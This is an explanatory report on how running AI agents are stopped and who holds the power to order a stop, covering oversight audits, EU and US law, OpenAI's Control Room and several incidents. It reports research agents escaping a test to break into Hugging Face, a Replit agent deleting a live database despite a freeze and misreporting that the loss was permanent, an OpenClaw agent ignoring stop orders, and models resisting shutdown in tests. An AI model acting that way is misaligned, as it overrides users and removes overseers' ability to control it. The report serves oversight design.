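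In this case, someone noticed the behaviour, and someone with the authority to do so suspended the model. OpenAI has not said who they were or how long the decision took. By the time the post appeared, the new system had been in use for several weeks. OpenAI had therefore learned how to supervise a very persistent model before the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not run its monitors on the ExploitGym tests. That weakens the argument that the company could not have known such monitoring was necessary.

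### What can outsiders see of the controls?

Customers can rarely study an agent's failures from the inside, so they need documents that explain where a person can step in. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about systems that act through tools. These were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each artifact described a particular function clearly, described it partially or left it unclear.

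| Function | What counted as a clear description | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | The tools, files or systems through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Traces | A history of the agent's steps | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints | A pause or review before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent checking | A checker that is separate from the agent or uses different evidence | 4 | 36 |
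| Recovery | A way to undo, compensate for or repair an outside effect | 2 | 38 |
| Contesting an action | A way for a person to challenge an action and get a review or remedy | 1 | 28 |

Most of the artifacts mentioned human review, but few specified when it happened, what the reviewer would see or what would happen if they objected. The only clear description of how to contest an action came from general research on system design, not from an account of a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that a detailed trace can become a substitute for accountability. The trace lets users discover what went wrong, but perhaps only when it is too late to prevent it.

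The audit measures only what the public can see, and a company might have good checkpoints that it never describes. Many of the research papers were about what agents can do, so their writers had little reason to discuss complaints or refunds. Omissions are more informative in the other 17 sources, where nine clearly described traces and only one clearly described a checkpoint. But that group is small, and Shi and DiFranzo chose the artifacts for their detail, not as a representative sample. They report that one person did the main coding and mention no check by a second person.

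Their advice on checkpoints is useful whatever the true figures are. They recommend that an agent ask just before an action that is important and hard to reverse, and show the person exactly what will change. For a purchase, that means the items and the final price. They advise against a prompt for every step because they expect it would lead to the same habitual clicking that Anthropic found. Fowler would probably have refused a prompt that said "Pay $31.43 for a dozen eggs?", especially if it was the only one he saw that afternoon.

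### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties, but only for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

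The two articles cover most of what a supervisor needs, but neither specifies how much time a supervisor must have or how many systems one person may watch. A regulator could argue that a person supervising forty agents lacks the "necessary support", but a deployer can't be sure of that from the text.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and appeared in the EU's official journal only nine days before that deadline. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

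Most current agents will not be covered even then. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a standalone system is high-risk only if its intended use falls within one of eight areas: employment, education, essential services, policing, migration and borders, courts and democratic processes, critical infrastructure, or biometrics.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act would normally require a human supervisor for an agent that ranks job applicants, but not for one that tidies a retailer's customer records. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it would not have required anyone to supervise OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests.

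General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same product can order lunch and sort job applications. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends on the intended purpose. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider can't escape the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, because its advertising and instructions count as well. Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the category either. That rule is sensible, given how little the approvers in Anthropic's experiment caught.

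## How is a running agent stopped, and what can a stop leave undone?

Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a stop button or a similar control, but a button stops only the system it is connected to. An agent's work usually runs across several systems with different owners, and part of it can continue after someone presses the button. A forum has to know which parts of the work each party could stop before it can decide who could have stopped the agent.

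### Six places to stop an agent

If the retailer whose agent merged customer records had noticed the problem halfway through, it could have tried to stop the agent in any of six places.

| Target | Who normally controls it | What can survive the stop |
|---|---|---|
| The process (the running program) | Whoever runs the machine, either the deployer or a vendor | Working credentials, and programs the agent has started elsewhere |
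| Credentials | The service that accepts them | The agent itself, and its access to other services |
| Network access | The network team of the deployer, or of the system under attack | The agent, and its work on machines it can still reach |
| The model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Commands already on their way, and scripts that need no model |
| Queued and scheduled tasks | Whoever runs the queue or scheduler | The task in progress |
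| Sub-agents | Whoever runs each of them | Any sub-agent that nobody has listed |

The obvious way to stop the agent is to end its process. An administrator can do this in seconds if the agent runs on the retailer's own server, but on a vendor's platform the retailer depends on whatever stop control the vendor offers. The agent's login to the customer database still works after the process ends. Many servers restart a failed program automatically, and a new copy of the agent could use that login to continue merging.

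The retailer could instead cancel that login. The agent would keep running and might still have access to the email system, but the database would refuse its requests. Only the service that accepts a credential can reliably cancel it, so OpenAI had to ask Hugging Face to cancel the ones its agents had collected. Cancellation can also take effect late, because some services check a credential only when a session begins.

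Cutting network access helps when the agent runs on computers the defender can't control. Hugging Face could not end programs on OpenAI's computers. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of Hugging Face's own report, dates the last recorded action in the intrusion to 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Cutting access protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI's tests ran for another six days.

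An agent also needs its model to choose each new step, so the model's developer can stop the agent by refusing its requests. This works even if the harness is on somebody else's computer, unless the agent's owner runs a freely downloadable model. But a script that the agent has already started doesn't need the model and will keep running. If the agent wrote a script to merge records in alphabetical order, the script will go on to merge all of them.

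Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already scheduled or delegated. The agent might have scheduled a second clean-up for 2 a.m., or handed half the work to a sub-agent. The scheduler will still start the clean-up on time, and the sub-agent will finish its half unless somebody knows to stop it.

In this example, the retailer would probably control the database login, the vendor the process, and the developer the model. None of them could have stopped everything, but that is a poor excuse for any of them if stopping the part it controlled would have been enough. Cancelling the database login would have prevented most of the remaining merges.

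### Pausing, ending, revoking and undoing

A pause suspends an agent but keeps its memory and its place in the task, so it can resume. A hard stop ends the process and loses anything the agent had not saved. Revocation withdraws the agent's credentials or permissions, and rollback reverses effects it has already caused. People may say "shut it down" for any of these, but the four actions suit different situations.

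A pause needs the least evidence, because a false alarm only delays the work. If OpenAI's systems allowed a pause on 27 June, the on-call staff could have paused the run instead of ending it or letting it continue. But a paused agent still has its credentials, and if it resumes the next day, it may act on outdated prices or records.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Amazon's Kiro, for example, chose to delete an environment and then recreate it. Stopping it just after the deletion would have left customers without the service until engineers rebuilt the environment. An agent that has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid may pay it again after a restart.

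Databases avoid leaving work half done by using transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. No transaction covers an agent's work across a bank, an inbox and a spreadsheet, so its deployer has to decide beforehand where it can safely stop. But leaving a task half done hardly matters when the agent is breaking into another company's servers.

Rollback also has limits. The retailer could restore yesterday's customer database, but it would lose today's genuine changes and could not recall an email sent to the wrong person. At Hugging Face, no rollback can make the private code that the agents copied secret again, though the agents seem to have destroyed very little. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's report, said that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services used a mode that only simulates the result, according to Fortune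 (2026).

### How much can an agent do before it stops?

The number of actions an agent takes before a halt depends on its speed and on three delays:

**actions before the halt = actions per minute × (detection time + decision time + execution time)**

Detection time lasts until someone who can respond hears about the problem. Decision time lasts until that person or someone else orders a stop. Execution time lasts until the agent can no longer act.

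The break-in at Hugging Face gives a realistic speed for an illustration. According to noze, Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, an average of about 5.3 a minute. Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes to reach the right person, who then takes another 30 minutes to decide, the time OpenAI now gives responders to rule out a serious alert. Suppose also that carrying out the order takes 35 seconds, OpenAI's figure for a control system it described in November 2026.

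| Stage | Time | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 160 |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 160 |
| Execution | 35 seconds | 3 |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | About 320 |

Execution is by far the smallest part. An instant switch would prevent three of these actions, whereas deciding in five minutes instead of thirty would prevent about 133.

The total of 320 actions depends on the assumptions behind it. On 10 July the agents averaged less than one action a minute, which would allow about 48 in the same hour, although a daily average doesn't show bursts of faster activity. Not every action causes harm, either. Fortune reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the whole attack failed, but a single success, such as finding a working password, can be enough to cause harm.

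The assumed delays are shorter than the actual delays in July. OpenAI made its first stops on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after its alert, which would be enough time for nearly 1,800 actions at the speed of 11 July. Hugging Face also lost time. According to noze's summary, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their priority or connect them in time.

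### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's new system, Control Room, tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research computers, including training, tests and data processing. In *Control Room*, OpenAI promises to halt a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene".

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and, if it doesn't, rejects the request. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

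If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it is working again. This is the right choice, even though it could needlessly interrupt a lot of research, because otherwise an agent or an intruder could escape a stop by disabling Control Room. OpenAI applies this rule to all research jobs with its most advanced models and is extending it to other research.

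A central list of jobs would have shortened the staged shutdown in July, because responders would not have had to search for each copy of the research model. The system would not have helped on 27 June, because the 35 seconds start only once somebody decides to stop a job.

Some automatic stops avoid that problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports on OpenAI's safety statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Under the new rules, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. In the illustration, this would remove the 30 minutes people take to decide, saving far more time than a faster switch would. The stop still depends on the monitoring detecting the connection.

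The 35-second figure also covers only the model's output. A command the agent sent a moment earlier may still take effect, and a program it started on another company's server can keep running. Any password the agent has copied stays valid until the service that accepts it cancels it. Control Room is for research, and OpenAI says it has separate procedures for taking its public products offline. A retailer whose agent is merging customer records therefore can't assume anyone will stop it in 35 seconds.

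### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms faced these problems before there were AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest stock traders in the United States, lost control of a program that sent its orders to the market. The program followed fixed rules, so it was not an agent, but it acted faster than anyone could check. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the failure in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

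In the days before, Knight had installed new software on the eight servers that ran the program, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, the company had moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. If anything reactivated the function, it would keep buying or selling after the order was complete.

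Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Each email named the program and an error with the old function. The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the worst of the damage, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. It responded with millions of orders, which led to about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Senior staff almost immediately saw an unusual position building up. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not linked to anything that could block an order. The screen they used didn't show the limits, and under the load it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

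Knight's technicians tried to find the cause while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly. That activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The company had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

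Knight's losses continued after the program stopped. The company owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. Nobody could simply reverse trades with thousands of other investors. The final loss was more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the program had run.

At Knight's speed of nearly 90,000 trades a minute, even a switch that took 35 seconds to work would have let through about 52,000 more trades. Human decisions are too slow to be the main protection for a system this fast. A rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that look like mistakes or duplicates, or that would take the firm past limits it has set in advance. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply.

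In its certificate, Knight stated only that it had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's client summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, highlights the need for controls that halt a system "in response to its own aberrant behavior".

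Knight already had such a control for some of one trading group's strategies, which stopped automatically if they exceeded their profit and loss limits. That makes its absence from the order program harder to excuse. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, it responded with changes meant to prevent only that problem. OpenAI similarly repaired one flaw in its software service in July 2026 and restarted the tests.

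Deployers of AI agents can use automatic limits too. The retailer could have blocked its agent after 50 merges in an hour, without anyone having to decide whether the merges were correct. Such limits work well for money, messages and deletions because software can count them. They don't work for a single act whose content is harmful, such as an email that reveals a customer's medical history.

### A freeze that was only an instruction

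In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The project was also under what he called a "code and action freeze". The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

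In software companies, a freeze is a period when nobody may change a live system. Staff usually obey a freeze because they understand it and could lose their jobs for ignoring it. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to delete the database. An enforced freeze would have removed that permission, so the delete command would have failed whatever the agent decided.

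Lemkin had built everything on Replit, so the company ran both the agent and the database and was in the best position to enforce a freeze. Lemkin had chosen to let an agent work on live data, but he had also clearly told it to stop making changes. A user who has given such an order should not have to answer for the agent's failure to follow it, unless he knew that nothing would enforce it.

The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion was permanent, and he apparently believed it. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of an app, including its database. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a university blog. Whoever is responsible for recovery should therefore know in advance what a rollback can restore, and not rely on the agent that caused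 the damage to tell them.

Replit's rollback discarded all changes made after the chosen point, including the user's. A user who had done work since then would have to decide whether undoing the agent's changes was worth losing their own.

### Running to the Mac mini

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had a similar problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. She had connected it to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her messages without asking, and continued despite the repeated orders to stop that she sent from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a ..." she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

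The agent was running on a Mac mini, a small computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue's later message to the agent, saying that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but this gives little assurance because the agent had already lost one instruction.

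Yue said the order to ask first disappeared during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's summary in *Incident 1542* (2026). A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness shortens long conversations, and the shortened version apparently left out the order. A permission setting in the harness would have survived compaction because it does not depend on what the model can still read.

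Yue met all four conditions for answerability. She knew what was happening, the inbox was hers, she had chosen to run the agent, and she was able to act, though this depended on how quickly she could get to the computer. Detection and decision took her little time, so nearly all the delay came from execution, unlike in the illustration. She might have been able to cut off the agent's access through her email provider instead, but few people would think of that while watching their messages disappear.

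The company or volunteers who build such a harness should answer for how a stop order reaches it. An order sent as another chat message works only if the model reads it, understands it and complies. The harness can avoid relying on the model by recognising the order and ending the process itself.

### A switch that somebody answers for

Lemkin and Yue both relied on instructions, which work only if the model follows them. A stop switch should work without the agent's cooperation, and the agent should have no permission to change it. This separation is more important because some models have resisted shutdown in tests. OpenAI similarly advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to set file and network limits independently, pause unclear or risky changes until a person approves them, and refuse an action if no review is available.

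A switch outside the agent also makes it easier to assign responsibility. If the switch fails to cut off the agent's access, whoever built or maintained it has to explain why. The deployer can blame the model when an agent ignores a message telling it to stop, and the developer can blame the wording of the message.

Somebody must also have the job of stopping the agent. Knight's senior staff watched the positions grow, and its technicians worked on the fault, but the company had not told them when to disconnect the program. If Knight had given one named person that job, the SEC could have asked that person why the program was still connected after five minutes. A company can share the job through a rota, as long as one named person is responsible at every hour of the week.

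Whoever holds the stop switch needs to know that it works, and only regular tests can show that. Before the 2012 failure, Knight's compliance staff had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the order program itself went wrong. In a better test, testers would start a harmless agent, let it create a sub-agent and schedule a task for later, and then order a stop without warning. They could time each stage and look for anything still running an hour afterwards.

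Some problems go unnoticed for days, so an agent's access should also end by default unless someone renews it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* lists short-lived credentials among the main lessons of the Hugging Face case. In the earlier illustration, a credential that expired after 20 minutes would have limited the agent to about 107 actions with it, even if nobody had noticed a problem. The limit disappears if software renews the credential automatically without checking what the agent is doing. Expiry can interrupt a task at a bad moment, so the deployer should time it to coincide with the safe stopping points.

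Each use of the switch should leave a record of who ordered the stop, when they first heard of the problem, what they knew, and what was still running afterwards. A forum can use those times to work out whether detection, decision or execution caused most of the delay, and question the person responsible for that stage. The record should also include decisions not to stop, such as the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June.

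## Who should hold the power to order a stop?

OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that an ExploitGym run could continue, but the final decision may have belonged to somebody else. An engineer who knows the command that ends a test may need permission to use it from an executive who probably doesn't know the command. The recognised authority to take a given decision is called a decision right. A company has to assign it deliberately, because being able to stop a test doesn't give someone the authority to do so.

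A company can require senior approval for every stop, or it can let any responder order one. Requiring approval prevents one nervous engineer from taking a whole product offline, and a manager is more likely to know what else depends on the system. But approval takes time, and the person who gives it has only second-hand evidence. If the responders to OpenAI's early-morning alert on 19 July had needed two hours to get an answer from an executive, agents working at the speed Hugging Face recorded on 11 July would have taken about 640 more actions.

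### False alarms and delays

A responder who is unsure about an alert may stop harmless work or let a harmful agent continue. Suppose p is the chance that the alert is genuine, H is the harm that a pause would then prevent, and C is the cost of pausing for nothing. Pausing is the better choice when:

**p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H)**

If a needless pause of an internal test wastes $20,000 of computing and staff time, and a genuine escape would cause $2 million of damage, the responder should pause the test when the chance that the alert is genuine is above about 1%. If the same alert concerned a public product, and shutting it down by mistake would cost customers $50 million, the responder should shut it down only if that chance were above about 96%.

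These figures are invented, and nobody knows p exactly during an alert. Still, they suggest that the right to order a stop should depend on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Any responder should be able to pause an internal test. Shutting down a product that millions of people use could more reasonably require senior approval, provided that the responder can meanwhile take a smaller step, such as suspending one account or one tool. The formula also leaves out how repeated false alarms affect the staff who receive them, but improving the monitors is a better response to that problem than making it harder to pause.

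Unlike the decision to stop a test, the decision to restart it should belong to a named senior person at the company, with a list of things to check. Another day's delay usually matters little, but restarting too early can repeat the harm.

### OpenAI's rules since the break-in

In its August technical report, OpenAI describes a stricter procedure. Its chain-of-thought monitors now notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes from detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment themselves. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page "within a short period of time".

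Responders thus have the authority to stop a test, and after 30 minutes they almost have a duty to. Anyone who wants the test to continue has to show that the alert is false, which roughly matches the result of the calculation above for internal tests. Automatic termination would cover cases where the person on call is asleep.

The rule depends on what counts as a false alert. Responders could have disagreed about whether the 27 June alert was false, because it was accurate but concerned a hacking test. OpenAI is preparing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A specific list would settle such disagreements. It is also unclear whether the 30-minute rule would have applied to the June alert, which came from a network security tool, because OpenAI sets out the rule in its plans for chain-of-thought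 monitors. OpenAI's promise to clarify decision rights also covers isolating systems and approving a restart, but the report doesn't name the roles that will hold those rights.

OpenAI has since used its own power to order stops on a larger scale. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Compared with the quick restart on 7 July, this pause suggests that OpenAI had learned to treat internet access as a reason to stop all related work, not just the run involved.

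Both pauses were voluntary, so OpenAI also chose when to end them. A company racing to release a model has a reason to restart early, and this is the best argument for giving someone outside the company the power to order a stop.

### The order of 12 June

The US government used such a power a month before the Hugging Face break-in, without any law written for AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from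 everyone.

The government claimed the authority to order a stop, but only Anthropic had the technical ability to carry it out. Anthropic's controls could not single out the people the order concerned. A company can apply a stop order only as precisely as its controls allow.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in the letter: officials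 feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could use the models.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used a type of letter that lets it privately impose an export licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. But a foreigner who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. It also notes that the letter applied to all foreign nationals, although the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from specified countries.

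A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

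The order stopped something quickly, as an emergency power should, but it was a poor exercise of accountability because a forum can't judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The government did not publish the letter, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that private, one-off orders like this leave the industry and the public unable to tell what threat the government is addressing.

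### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before Congress would replace such improvisation with a defined procedure. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year and could change them.

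The department would have to issue rules within 90 days requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular accounts or all users, and shut the system down. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu points out that no law currently guarantees this ability. In writing the rules, the department would have to consider graded measures for cases with evidence of a credible risk. A company could slow the system down, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Full shutdown would be the most severe measure.

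| Stage | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Order | The Secretary of Homeland Security finds that a covered incident has occurred, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and may order a proportionate response |
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its activity), notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
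| After confirmation | The department checks compliance, for example by an audit or inspection |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | The Secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it |

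The Secretary would also have to report to Congress on each order. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The requirement to preserve evidence is useful because a hurried shutdown can destroy what a forum needs later. The compliance check could also catch leftovers, such as the saved model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that proposals for kill switches don't make clear who may use them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. The bill is clear about who may use the switch, fairly clear about what it shuts off, and much less clear about when its use is justified.

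A covered incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, however small the harm. On a literal reading, an agent that spends $31.43 on eggs when its user asked only for the price might qualify. The response would have to be proportionate, so that purchase would not lead to a shutdown, but the Secretary would have a lot of discretion over incidents between these extremes.

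The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and the research model that did most of the damage wasn't being offered to anyone. Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion once a system affects computers outside the test.

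Even a perfectly worded power to order a stop would have done little against the attack on Hugging Face, because the government would have needed to know which company to order. OpenAI itself did not connect the attack to its tests until 20 July, a day after it had begun stopping them.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. In October, PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* page, on a site that tracks legislation, listed twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. If the bill fails, Lieu can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

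### Arguments against a government switch

Critics of government stop powers worry most about abuse, and the June export order supports their concern. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic from its work, and the company was challenging that decision in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the exclusion had been right. CEPA, a policy institute, observed that within 24 hours of a company's complaint, the government disabled a model it had reviewed before launch. A future Secretary could order a shutdown to punish a company that had offended the administration, or threaten a shutdown to win a concession.

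The usual reply is that a statute would restrain this behaviour. Without one, the administration used export control, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require a finding, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But the official who gave the order would also hear the first appeal, and a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled. The bill also does not forbid Commerce from sending another export letter. It would restrain abuse better if it made its own procedure the only lawful way to order an emergency shutdown.

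A switch could also attract attackers. Someone who forged a government order, or broke into the system that carries orders out, could cut off a service that hundreds of millions of people use. The bill reduces this danger by leaving the controls with the company instead of the government, but the company's controls remain a target. For example, OpenAI's Control Room blocks requests when it is down, so a saboteur could halt research by disabling it. Companies can require two people to confirm a full shutdown and verify any order through a separate channel, while still letting one responder pause a test.

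A stop can also harm people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses, and a hospital or power company could lose more than a few hours of office work. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models, which must have reduced the disruption. Under the bill, the department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and the bill's graded measures include moving services to a backup. A backup works only if somebody has built and tested it, so a deployer that can't function without one model should be accountable for that choice.

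The hardest problem is that a stop order may not reach every copy of a model. An order works on a company that runs a model on its own servers, but once people have downloaded the model's weights, its developer can't switch off their copies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop the spread of advanced AI through export controls. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used a freely downloadable model, as the company at first suspected, an order to the developer would not have stopped them, and the government would have had to find the computers running the agents.

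### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026, citing the problem of reach. Members of both houses of Parliament had proposed adding one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called such powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

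On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

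This is a good answer to the fear of a foreign superintelligence, but a weaker one to an agent attacking a hospital from a data centre in Britain. Shutting down that data centre, or just the part running the agent, could protect the hospital even if the same model kept running in other countries. A partial stop can be worth having, as it was when Hugging Face cut off its attackers' network access.

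The government was open to some new powers. A week before the refusal, ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October they proposed their own clause, which would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause. Such powers may help a government discover a danger earlier, but they don't determine who would then order a stop.

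### Should the government go to court first?

In its June statement, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe deployments, as long as the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate part of the draft, on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

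A court hearing would have been a good remedy for what happened in June. Commerce would have had to present the jailbreak, Anthropic could have shown that other models found the same flaws, and a judge could have asked why an order about military intelligence had to cover the company's own staff. There is often time for a hearing when the question is whether a company may release or keep selling a model.

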